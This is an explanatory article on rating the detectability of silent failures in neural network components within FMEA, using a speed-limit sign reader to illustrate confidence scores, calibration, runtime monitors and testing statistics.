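# Rating the detectability of silent failures in neural network components

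## Failure analysis, detection ratings and silent failures

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for finding how a product could fail, before it reaches its users, and deciding which failures deserve attention first. A team of engineers lists the ways each part of a design or step of a production process could fail. The team then scores each failure for how bad it would be, how often it is likely to happen and how likely it is to be detected in time. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces the idea to 1949 and a United States military standard. Ford brought it into car making in the 1970s, and hospitals and makers of medical products now use it.

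Detection is hard to rate when the component is a neural network. A broken sensor tends to stop sending data or to send implausible values, but a network's wrong answer has the same form as a correct one and often comes with a high confidence score.

### What the worksheet records

An FMEA worksheet has one row for each failure. The row starts with the item, its function and the failure mode, which is how the item fails to do its job. Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, give the example of a bearing that cracks. The team then looks for the cause, such as a flaw in the steel, and the effect on the whole machine. The same event can be a cause, mode or effect, depending on which level of the system the team is analysing. For example, a misread road sign is a failure mode of the sign-reading software and a cause of the car's speeding.

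The team next lists the controls already in place. Prevention controls make the cause less likely to arise, while detection controls reveal the cause or the failure mode if it arises anyway. Taking these controls into account, the team assigns three ratings from 1 to 10, where higher is worse.

Severity (S) rates how serious a failure's effect is. In the charts in VDA QMC's *New global FMEA standard* (2018), a presentation by the quality centre of the German car industry association, 10 stands for an effect on safe driving or on people's health and 1 for no discernible effect. Occurrence (O) rates how often the cause is likely to produce the failure. The detection rating (D) runs from 1, almost certain to be detected, to 10, not detectable. Car makers apply D to tests before release and have a separate monitoring rating (M) for detection and response while the product is in use. Other fields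 use D more broadly. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which applies FMEA to checks on radiotherapy, defines it as the likelihood that a failure will remain undetected.

### From risk priority number to action priority

For decades teams ranked their rows by the risk priority number (RPN), the product of the three ratings:

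RPN = S × O × D

The product of the three ratings lies between 1 and 1,000, and teams worked down from the highest numbers until time or money ran out. Multiplication gives the ratings equal weight, so faults of very different severity can tie. Quality Digest (2020) compares a production fault rated S = 10, O = 8, D = 3 with one rated S = 3, O = 8, D = 10. Both score 240, although the first can kill a customer if it goes undetected and the second is a minor annoyance.

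Multiplying the ratings is also mathematically questionable, because they are ranks and a step from 10 to 9 does not necessarily mean a tenth fewer unnoticed failures. The PTCOG report acknowledges that the scales for O and D are highly non-linear but keeps the product for consistency and convenience. The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), the American body whose manual many suppliers followed, advised against using the RPN as the primary means of assessing risk (AIAG, 2008).

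In 2019 AIAG and the German association, the VDA, merged their manuals into one handbook. As AIAG (2019) announced, it replaced the RPN with an action priority of High, Medium or Low, which the team looks up in a table. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detection. Barsalou condenses it into a matrix, and the part for severity 9 and 10, which covers danger to people and breaches of regulations, looks like this:

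| Occurrence | D = 1 | D = 2–4 | D = 5–6 | D = 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

If the priority is High, the team must either improve the controls or document why the present ones are adequate. For Medium the team should do one or the other, and for Low it may choose to. VDA QMC stresses that the labels rank the need for action and do not measure risk. According to a correction sheet (AIAG, 2020), the priority does not change if the team takes no action.

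The change matters in practice. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings and found that 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100, a cut-off that some companies use, while only 3,199 were classed as High. But 249 of the High combinations had an RPN below 100, so a company relying on that cut-off would have passed them over.

For a dangerous failure with an occurrence rating (O) of 6 or above, D does not affect the priority, although the team still needs evidence about detection if it wants to argue that its controls are adequate. For a rare dangerous failure (O of 2 or 3), D determines the priority. Lowering D from 10 to 6 changes the priority from High to Medium, and at D = 4 it is Low and no further action is required. A detection rating alone can therefore remove a potentially fatal failure from the list of required work, which is a good reason to ask where that rating came from.

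### A network that reads speed-limit signs

Suppose a neural network reads speed-limit signs for a car's cruise control. It receives a camera image and returns one entry from a fixed list of speed limits and "no sign". The cruise control adopts the limit. Two possible failure modes are reporting 80 when the sign shows 30 and reporting "no sign" when there is one. Before the team adds any detection control, the rows for these two failure modes might read as follows.

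| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | Detection control | S | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 80 where the sign says 30 | Too few training images of worn or dirty signs | Car may speed up to 80 in a 30 zone | None | 10 | 10 |
| Reports no sign | Glare, or a branch across the sign | Car keeps to the earlier, higher limit | None | 10 | 10 |

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) includes a failure analysis worksheet that lists eight failure modes, starting with a wrong class and a missing output. On the paper's three-level severity scale, reading a 30 sign as 80 is in the highest level, and mistaking a pedestrian crossing for a school crossing is in the lowest. The paper then tests three networks on half of a set of 12,630 photographs of traffic signs. The best network classified 98.13% correctly and made about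 118 errors, 17 of them in the most severe level.

They compute risk as probability times severity and leave out detection because the system works in real time. Real-time operation does make detection harder, because any check has to finish before the car acts on the reading. But without a detection factor, an error that some check would have caught counts as much as one that reaches the cruise control undetected.

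Speed-limit assistance performs worse on the road than 98% accuracy suggests. Thatcham Research, a British centre that tests cars for the insurance industry, examined the feature in several models. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that the best car, a BMW i5, displayed the right limit over 98.39% of the distance driven but handled only 90.3% of the changes in limit correctly. The distance figure is higher because most of any journey lies between changes. An MG displayed the wrong limit in roughly one event in four, and every car at times showed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 15 or 100 mph. Such systems commonly combine a camera with map data, so these failure rates are for the whole function and not for a network alone, but they still make it hard to treat a misread sign as a remote possibility.

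Only a little of the network's inner working is needed here. Its layers turn the pixels into features, numbers that grow or shrink with patterns in the image such as a red ring or the curve of a digit. The last layer combines the features into one score for each class. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

probability of a class = e^(score of that class) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

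Suppose a network has only three classes, and an image of a 30 sign produces scores of 6 for "80", 3 for "30" and 1 for "no sign". Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. The network reports 80, and its confidence is the largest of the three probabilities, 0.947. Softmax uses only the scores, not the true content of the sign, so a wrong answer can receive high confidence. Gao and colleagues warn that high probabilities do not always indicate correctness.

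### Silent failures

*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the computer systems that serve language models, divides failures into loud and silent ones. A loud failure produces an error message, a crash or a timeout, which engineers have well-practised routines for handling. In a silent failure, the system returns its normal success code and passes every health check but gives a wrong answer. According to the catalogue, silent failures are under-represented in incident records because nothing flags them. An FMEA team that estimates occurrence from past incidents will therefore set O too low for the failures whose D is worst.

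In the sign reader, a dead camera is an obvious failure, while misreading a 30 sign as 80 or missing a sign entirely is a silent one. A missed sign may be harder to notice than a misread one, because "no sign" is the correct output for most of any drive.

*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) uses "silent failure" to mean a wrong prediction with a high confidence score. The idea extends to any failure detector, meaning any mechanism that accepts or flags an output while the system is running. Examples are a confidence score with a cut-off, a comparison with a map, and a second network that reads the same sign. A silent failure is then a wrong output that no detector flags.

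Each output is right or wrong, and the detector either accepts or flags it, so there are four cases. The table shows invented numbers for a network that reads 10,000 signs and gets 200 of them wrong, with a detector that flags every reading with a confidence below 0.90.

| | Detector accepts | Detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| Output right (9,800) | Correct output, used: 9,310 | False alarm: 490 |
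| Output wrong (200) | Silent failure: 80 | Caught failure: 120 |

The missed-failure rate is the share of wrong outputs that the detector accepts, here 80 out of 200, or 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that it flags, here 490 out of 9,800, or 5%. Research papers often label the four cases as true and false positives and negatives, and Bungert and colleagues point out that these labels then describe the detector's decision rather than the classifier's. In their usage, a silent failure is a false negative even when the classifier's own error is a false positive, such as calling a benign mole malignant.

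The cut-off of 0.90 is the detector's threshold, which the engineers choose. At 0.90, the reading of 80 with a confidence of 0.947 passes. If they raise the threshold to 0.97, the detector flags that reading, along with every correct reading whose confidence lies between 0.90 and 0.97. Missed failures might fall to 50 out of 200 (25%) while false alarms rise to 1,470 out of 9,800 (15%). A detector that flags everything misses no failures but is useless, so a missed-failure rate means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

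The table also shows how the worksheet handles a silent failure, which requires both a wrong output and a detector that accepts it. O covers the wrong output, and D covers the acceptance. The missed-failure rate is calculated only over wrong outputs, so it doesn't measure how often the network errs. A more accurate network gets a better O, but its D improves only if the detector catches a larger share of the remaining errors.

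A weakness of this division of labour is that, as Shefa and Topcu observe, FMEA looks at the failures of individual components and is poorly suited to failures that arise from interactions between them. Bungert and colleagues describe silent failures as cases that break both the classifier and its confidence score. If the same dirty sign or low sun causes both the network and the detector to fail, a D that the team took from ordinary test images will be too optimistic on the days when errors are most common.

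Engineers have several candidates for the "detection control" column. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), a study of perception in automated driving, proposes out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data, as a measure against unfamiliar objects, and uncertainty estimation against shifts in the data. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) outlines an "AI-FMEA" that connects each failure mode with its causes, observable signals and controls. However, listing a control does not show how many failures it catches. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), the worst D rating applies when the probability that a failure passes undetected is above 0.2. The invented detector misses 40% of wrong readings at one threshold and 25% at the other, so it would not have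 improved the rating on that scale. Which controls justify lowering D from 10, and on what evidence?

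## Why a neural network gives no sign when it is wrong

The easiest entry for the "detection control" column is the network's own confidence score, because the network already computes it. Confidence often falls when the network errs, as a team relying on the score assumes, but many errors still come with a high score, and some come with no score.

Simple software can detect a dead camera or a crashed program without having the correct reading. A neural network that misreads a sign does not produce a visible fault like these, so detecting the error requires other information about what the sign shows.

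### Every image receives a class

Softmax distributes a total of 1 over the available classes, so a network whose only classes are "80", "30" and "no sign" has to divide its confidence among those three even when the car passes a 20 sign. Suppose a clear 30 sign produces scores of 6 for "30", 3 for "80" and 1 for "no sign", while the unfamiliar 20 sign matches every class poorly and produces 1, −2 and −4. Each score in the second set is 5 lower than in the first. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the network reads both images as "30" with a confidence of 0.947. A network can show uncertainty between two classes by scoring them about equally, but softmax discards the fact that all the scores were low.

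In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its confidence averaged 0.95 on new photographs of the same kinds. It averaged 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and 0.83 on smoothed random noise. A network with no preference among the ten classes would give each 0.10. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the new animal and vehicle photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

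### Training rewards ever larger scores

Engineers usually train a classifier by minimising a quantity called cross-entropy. For a single training image it is

loss = −log(probability of the true class)

A network might give a training image of an 80 sign scores of 6 for "80", 3 for "30" and 1 for "no sign". It already reads the image correctly, with a probability of 0.947 and a loss of 0.055. If training doubles all three scores, the probability rises to 0.997 and the loss falls to 0.0025, although the image is no clearer. The loss would reach zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which no finite scores can produce.

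*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows where this leads for linear classifiers when a linear boundary can divide the data without error. As training continues, the boundary settles towards the position with the widest margin on either side. The weights, the adjustable numbers that produce the scores, grow without limit because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the loss has no finite minimum on such data. Deep networks are not linear, but *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) reports that their scores also grew during training, for unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones.

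Stopping training earlier can leave a network less accurate. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) describe a network whose probabilities on test images got worse late in training while its share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%. An engineer who selects networks by accuracy will keep the later version. Guo and colleagues also found that confidence was less trustworthy in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights, though they did not claim to have shown the cause.

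### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that a common type of network can give a confidence arbitrarily close to 1 on inputs unlike anything in its training data. These networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the pixel values.

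Now take almost any image and multiply all its pixel values by a growing factor α. The input crosses some regions, but there are finitely many, and past a certain point it stays in one of them for good. From there on,

score of a class = α × (slope for that class) + constant

The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead, and its lead grows in proportion to α. Suppose there are three classes, the constants are zero, and the leading class is ahead of both others by 0.5 at α = 1. Its confidence is 0.45. At α = 10 the lead is 5 and the confidence is 0.987, and at α = 20 the confidence is 0.9999. The proof requires that no two classes have the same slope within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

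A confidence threshold doesn't help here, because the confidence eventually exceeds any threshold below 1 as α grows. Dividing all scores by a constant only raises the α at which this happens. The problem does depend on the architecture, though. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which compute scores from an input's distance to stored examples, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data.

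Pixel values in a real image have an upper limit, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to camera images. To see how much of the effect remained, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. The network that recognised animals and vehicles was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images. Training it to give low confidence on noise cut that share to 3.4% without reducing accuracy, but its average confidence on photographs of unfamiliar objects stayed at 76%.

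For the sign reader, the theorem is relevant mainly to inputs such as a corrupted frame. A dirty 30 sign is much closer to the training images, and the network misreads it because its features fall on the wrong side of a boundary between classes. The network's confidence reflects how far the features are past that boundary, whether or not any training image had similar features.

### A missed object has no score

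When the sign reader outputs "no sign", it still attaches a confidence to that answer. Many perception systems instead use an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence score. If the detector misses a pedestrian, it draws no box. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that missed detections therefore have no confidence to evaluate and need separate treatment. A wrong label is easier to deal with because the car still detects that something is there, and later checks have a box to examine.

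Misses are common. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, ran YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on 2,693 everyday photographs containing 10,777 labelled people. With a score cut-off of 0.5, it detected 64.3% of them and missed about 3,850. Lowering the cut-off would recover some of these people but also produce more boxes around things that are not people.

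Rejecting uncertain boxes makes this problem worse. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examined a detector that finds cars in laser scans and withholds any box whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. When it withholds a correct box, the planning software receives no box for that car. Their performance target limits the share of accepted boxes that are wrong, so a detector that accepted no boxes would meet it. They therefore call for a second target, a minimum share of real cars whose boxes must reach the planning software.

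Missing an object in a single frame seldom matters, because tracking software retains objects from earlier frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyzes a case in which the network misses a stopped car ahead. After nine consecutive misses the tracking software drops the car, and five more lead to a crash. An empty output is normal on a clear road, so all 14 misses could pass without triggering an alarm.

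Engineers can train a separate monitor to predict a detector's misses from the image or from the detector's internal features. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, built an early one for traffic signs. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, compared monitors for two detectors on driving images from two datasets. A monitor that used only the detector's output scores failed to flag 17% to 42% of the frames in which the detector had missed a vehicle or person. Their own monitor, which uses features from several layers, failed to flag 3% to 21%.

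The 3% figure alone makes the monitor look better than it is. Keser and Knoll also report the AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a random failure as more suspect than a random correct output, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the 3% case the AUROC was 0.72, so the monitor can catch 97% of failures only if it also flags at least 26% of the frames in which nothing is wrong.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

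Where a score does exist, engineers can adjust it to match the facts. A network is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right, so that of all answers given at 0.80, 80% are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and computes

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

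If half the answers have an average confidence of 0.95 and are right 90% of the time, and the other half average 0.70 and are right 72% of the time, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.035.

Guo and colleagues made the subject prominent in 2017, when they found that the accurate networks of the day were typically overconfident, with an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by a single number T before applying softmax. Engineers choose the T that minimizes cross-entropy on labelled images not used in training. With T = 2, the scores of 6, 3 and 1 become 3, 1.5 and 0.5, and the confidence drops from 0.947 to 0.766. Scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so the network makes the same mistakes.

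Neural networks can no longer be assumed to be overconfident on average. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested several generations of networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the newer ones were underconfident. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured an even larger calibration error in another recent network. Temperature scaling removed most of the error in each case.

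| Source | Network tested on ImageNet | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| Hekler and colleagues | Vision Transformer | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| Hekler and colleagues | ConvNeXt | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| Hao and colleagues | EVA02-Large | 0.262 | 0.030 |

The papers form their groups in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) lists an even higher starting value, 0.40, for an ImageNet classifier that is right 79% of the time. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.21 of that, and the rest must be underconfidence.

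Correcting a network's underconfidence raises the confidence of its wrong answers as well as its right ones. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), networks that classified brain tumours in MRI scans were mildly underconfident, and an average T of 0.62 reduced the ECE from about 0.07 to 0.02. Applied to the 30 sign that the sign reader took for an 80, the same T would raise the confidence from 0.947 to 0.992. A detector with its threshold at 0.97 would flag the misreading before the correction but accept it afterwards. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), scaling with T below 1 consistently increased confidence in incorrect predictions when the networks were applied to chest X-rays from a different source.

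The engineers could raise the threshold to compensate, but the trade-off between missed failures and false alarms would hardly change, because temperature scaling leaves the ranking of images by confidence largely intact. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) notes that the method cannot create a "discriminative signal where none exists". A lower ECE therefore does not justify lowering D.

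### Confident errors from a calibrated network

Even a perfectly calibrated network still makes some errors with high confidence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated sign reader gives 10,000 answers, each with a confidence of 0.99. About 9,900 are right and 100 are wrong. If the system flags answers below a confidence threshold, a threshold of 0.90 lets all 100 errors through, and any threshold above 0.99 flags the 9,900 correct answers along with the errors.

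A network that reads 98% of signs correctly could assign a confidence of 0.98 to every reading. Its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for finding errors. A network that gave 0.60 to every correct reading and 0.50 to every wrong one would be badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.55 would catch every mistake. Bungert and colleagues therefore treat calibration and the prevention of silent failures as separate tasks, and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) criticises research that conflates them.

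Calibration is still useful in failure analysis because it lets a team estimate how many errors will go undetected. The expected number of silent failures is the sum of 1 minus the confidence over all accepted answers, which in this example is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. This estimate is valid only while the network remains calibrated, and a change in operating conditions can make the calibration inaccurate.

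## Detection before release and monitoring in operation

The "detection control" column of a worksheet can hold a test that engineers run before release or a monitor that runs in the car. For the sign reader, a test on photographs of dirty signs may show that the network tends to misread them, but it can't catch an individual error on the road. If the network reads a dirty 30 sign as an 80, the car has to detect the error before it speeds up. A single score for both controls doesn't show whether it can.

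### The detection and monitoring scales

In car making, the detection rating (D) covers only tests. Omnex's *AIAG VDA DFMEA for Practitioners* (2019), a training course on the joint AIAG and VDA handbook, defines D as an estimate of how reliably a control reveals a failure or its cause before the product goes into production. D therefore excludes a confidence threshold that flags readings while the car is on the road.

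The handbook covers such controls in a supplement called FMEA-MSR, for "monitoring and system response". According to AIAG, the supplement uses the same severity scale but has its own scales for monitoring (M) and frequency (F). F replaces O and rates how often the cause arises over the vehicle's life. *J1739* (2021), an FMEA standard from the American engineering society SAE International, has since added the same supplement.

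The table shows the two scales side by side. The D column follows the final 2019 edition, with a later correction to D = 7, and the M column follows the draft that VDA QMC presented in November 2018.

| Rating | D: tests before release | M: detection and response in use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No test method yet | No monitoring, or none that acts in time |
| 9 | Test not designed for this failure | Almost never detects it in relevant conditions |
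| 8 | New, unproven test | Detects it in very few relevant conditions |
| 7 | New, unproven test, early enough to change production tools | Low probability of detection or timely response |
| 6 | Proven test to failure, late in development | Works in many conditions |
| 5 | Proven degradation test, late in development | Works in very many conditions |
| 4 | Proven pass-fail test, early | Works in most conditions |
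| 3 | Proven test to failure, early | Automatic and timely, with high probability |
| 2 | Proven degradation test, early | Always automatic and timely in relevant conditions |
| 1 | Failure cannot occur, or the test always finds it | Always automatic and timely in any condition |

A pass-fail test compares a result with a limit, which for the sign reader could be a minimum accuracy on a fixed set of images. A test to failure raises the load until the item fails, so the sign reader could be shown increasingly blurry images until it misreads one. A degradation test tracks the decline as the load rises, for example by plotting the sign reader's accuracy against blur. Between 2 and 9, D depends on how mature the test method is and when it is used. A team can reach D = 4 without stating what share of the network's weaknesses its test would find.

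The M scale is closer to what a driver cares about, but the draft uses words such as "many" and "most" without giving percentages, which leaves room for interpretation. The final wording also differs from the draft in places. The Japanese Standards Association's English and Japanese correction sheet, *AIAG & VDA FMEA ハンドブック 初版 正誤票* (2020), shows that M = 5 still refers to "very many" operating conditions but now requires the response to come in time. Teams should therefore take M from the corrected final table. Omnex warns against comparing ratings between teams, even for products that look identical, because the ratings are subjective.

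On an in-service detection scale from the reliability engineering website Accendo Reliability (2018), a 6 means that planned offline testing will most likely find the failure. This works for a crack, which is still there at the next inspection. But when a neural network misreads a road sign, the error lasts a few seconds and leaves nothing for a mechanic to find, so a 6 would be useless for rating that network.

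A worksheet may also have no M rating. Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs* advises that a design without monitoring or response components does not need the supplement. This advice is risky for a neural network, because a team that skips the supplement would never record the M of 10 that a missing monitor should receive.

### Detection in time

A monitor that flags the error too late also gets M = 10. The deadline is the fault-tolerant time interval, which the corrected handbook defines as the minimum time between a fault and the hazard if no safety mechanism acts. The first printing said "maximum" and confused this interval with the fault handling time interval, which is the time that detection and response take. The Japanese Standards Association's sheet shows that the original rule for M = 10 compared monitoring and response with the handling time, which is circular. The corrected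 rule compares them with the time available before harm.

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 km/h when the network outputs 80, and the cruise control accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared. If the team considers 50 km/h dangerous on that road, the car reaches that speed in 3.7 seconds. A comparison with map data that takes half a second is fast enough, even with another second to cancel the acceleration. Engineers who review recorded drives a week later may find every misreading, but their review still rates M = 10 for this failure. It can improve the training data, which can lower F. In the earlier case of a stopped car, where 14 consecutive misses ended in a crash, a monitor that needed 20 frames to raise an alarm would also rate M = 10, even if it caught every miss.

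Monitoring must also meet a stricter standard than testing to change the action priority. For a failure with S = 10 and F = 3, the draft table of VDA QMC gives High whenever M is 4 or worse. In the design FMEA, D = 4 was enough to lower a similarly rare and dangerous failure to Low. If a sign reader errs often enough to reach F = 5 or higher, the draft gives High whatever M is, because even a good monitor then produces frequent warnings and unscheduled workshop visits.

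### Diagnostic coverage

Makers of safety-related electronics express detection as a percentage:

diagnostic coverage = rate of dangerous failures detected and controlled ÷ rate of all dangerous failures

Diagnostic coverage, a concept from hardware, is the share of dangerous failures that checks catch. Suppose the camera's processor has 100 dangerous failures per billion hours, 80 from memory errors and 20 from clock faults. A memory check catches 99% of the memory errors and a timer catches 60% of the clock faults. Together they catch 79.2 + 12 = 91.2 of the 100 failures, so the diagnostic coverage is 91.2%.

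Part 5 of ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, covers hardware. Its Annex D rates the diagnostic coverage of typical safety mechanisms as low (60%), medium (90%) or high (99%), as the Chinese guide *汽车电子功能安全标准ISO26262解析(七)* explains. Mechanisms at these levels miss 40, 10 and 1 out of every 100 dangerous failures, respectively. The 2011 edition marks Annex D as informative, meaning that it offers guidance but sets no requirements (ISO, 2011). The FMEA handbook refers teams to the 2018 version of the annex to judge how effective their monitoring is before they rate M.

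The invented detector from the first section has a missed-failure rate of 40%, so it catches 60% of wrong readings. This figure is only loosely comparable to low diagnostic coverage. The detector just flags failures, and a flagged failure counts towards diagnostic coverage only if the car then does something safe in time. The hardware percentage is also based on physical faults that recur at a fairly steady rate, whereas the sign reader's errors depend on the scene in front of the camera.

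Engineers calculate diagnostic coverage in an FMEDA (failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis), which lists each component's failure modes, assigns diagnostics to them and adds up the rates. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide whose scope includes AI models, calls the method's potential for pure software "very limited". Software has no standardised failure probabilities, so teams often rely on assumptions from experience, and the guide warns that they may produce extensive documentation that adds nothing to safety. It still finds the method useful for examining plausibility checks and other logical diagnostics.

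Detection is easier to measure for a neural network than for most software because the team can run the network on labelled images, count its errors and count how many of them the detector flagged. The measured percentage holds only for conditions like those in the images, and it may not be acceptable under safety standards.

### What a test can show about a network

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) traces how a weakness in a network leads to dangerous behaviour. Limits in the training data or the network's design create an insufficiency, a particular input triggers it, and the network produces a wrong output. A safety-related failure follows only if later processing does not compensate for that output. In the sign reader, too few training images of dirty signs leave the network with unreliable features. The network then reads a dirty 30 sign as an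 80, no check rejects the reading, and the car speeds up. Design measures, such as better data and testing, act on the early part of this chain, while measures during operation, such as plausibility checks, have to stop the errors that remain.

Ideally, a team would prove that the network meets its requirements for every input within the assumed operating conditions. Burton regards this as impractical and uses a measured rate instead:

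measured failure rate = tested inputs on which the output breaks a requirement ÷ all tested inputs

The team accepts the network if 1 minus its measured failure rate exceeds a chosen minimum. The formula gives every tested input equal weight, so the test images have to reflect the mix of conditions on the road, which nobody knows exactly. Burton concludes that any measured failure rate can only approximate the real one.

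The accuracy of the approximation depends partly on the number of failures. The best network that Gao and colleagues tested made about 118 errors on 6,315 photographs, or 1.9%. If the photographs were a random sample of the scenes a car encounters, the true rate would lie between about 1.5% and 2.2% with 95% confidence. For the 17 most severe errors, the estimate is 0.27% and the range is 0.16% to 0.43%, so the test measures the rate of the most important errors less precisely relative to its size.

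When a test finds no failures at all, the rate may still be above zero. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The result is called the rule of three. After 3,000 signs without an error, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. To show a rate below one in a million, it needs about three million signs without an error. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n.

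Independent evidence is hard to get from camera data. Thirty video frames of the same sign are closer to one test than to thirty, because the dirt and the light hardly change between them. If the team finds an error, retrains the network on that image and repeats the test, the old images no longer provide independent evidence.

Testing can also find groups of inputs on which the network performs poorly, if the team labels the images by condition. Suppose a network misreads 200 of 10,000 test images, and 60 of those errors fall among just 300 images of dirty signs. The error rate is 20% for dirty signs and 1.4% for the rest. On winter roads where a fifth of the signs are dirty, the overall rate would rise from 2% to about 5% with no change to the network. Estimates from small groups are less certain. If the network makes no errors on 30 images of snow-covered signs, the team can conclude only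 that the error rate for such signs is probably below 10%.

Burton therefore recommends tests that include edge cases and represent each class of input, and considers black-box testing alone insufficient in most cases. Further evidence has to come from targeted tests of the network's weaknesses and from knowing how well the operation-time measures work. Even excellent testing does not identify which individual readings will be wrong in operation.

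The usual link between D and safety is weaker for neural networks. Engineers can redesign a bracket that cracks in a test so that the failure disappears, but retraining a network that misreads dirty signs can make the error rarer and will seldom eliminate it. The team may then release a network with a known weakness, a proven test (D = 4) and a low occurrence rating (O = 3). For S = 10 the action priority is Low, even if the car cannot detect the remaining errors. The low D is correct by definition, since the test did reveal the weakness, but the worksheet lacks a monitoring rating (M) for how well the car detects errors in operation.

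### Failures that no runtime check catches

Some of the remaining errors may be undetectable by any monitor in the car. Burton's examples of operation-time measures are redundant calculations, plausibility checks and suppressing outputs for unfamiliar inputs. If the sign reader misses a sign, suppressing its output achieves nothing, because the car already keeps its previous limit when the output is "no sign". A map can reveal the error only if it contains the sign. At new roadworks with a temporary limit, a car with one camera and last month's map has no independent information about the sign, so M for a missed temporary sign is 10.

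The team can then put more effort into training and testing, add another source of information, or restrict where the function operates. Burton expects that for many applications a convincing safety argument will require narrowing the operating scenarios or accepting that the function is sometimes unavailable. In the roadworks case, the cruise control could hand speed control back to the driver whenever the car recognises cones or barriers. This works only if the car recognises them, so roadworks recognition needs its own row.

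Failures that nobody has thought of get neither a D nor an M. VDA points out that FMEA covers only the functions and states the team knows about, which excludes unspecified or unmodelled states. FMEA-MSR has the same limit for operating states. If no one on the team imagines a lorry with a speed-limit sticker on its tailgate, the worksheet has no row for a network that reads the sticker as a road sign. The gap is especially serious for learned components, because their developers do not write down the rules the network uses to tell a road sign from a sticker.

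### One control in two scores

Suppose a comparison with map data catches 60% of the sign reader's wrong readings, and the team has no test for dirty signs. With S = 10 and O = 3, the correct D is 10 and the action priority is High. If the team enters the map comparison as a detection control and sets D to 4, the priority drops to Low and nobody has to develop the missing test. If the team then enters the same comparison in the FMEA-MSR to justify a better M, both worksheets look safer because of one control that does not help engineers find the weakness before release.

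Out of 10,000 readings, 200 are wrong and the comparison misses 40% of them, leaving 80 silent failures. A team that counts the comparison twice, once as detection and again as monitoring, would wrongly expect 200 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 32. Neither worksheet would reveal the mistake, because the ratings do not multiply in this way.

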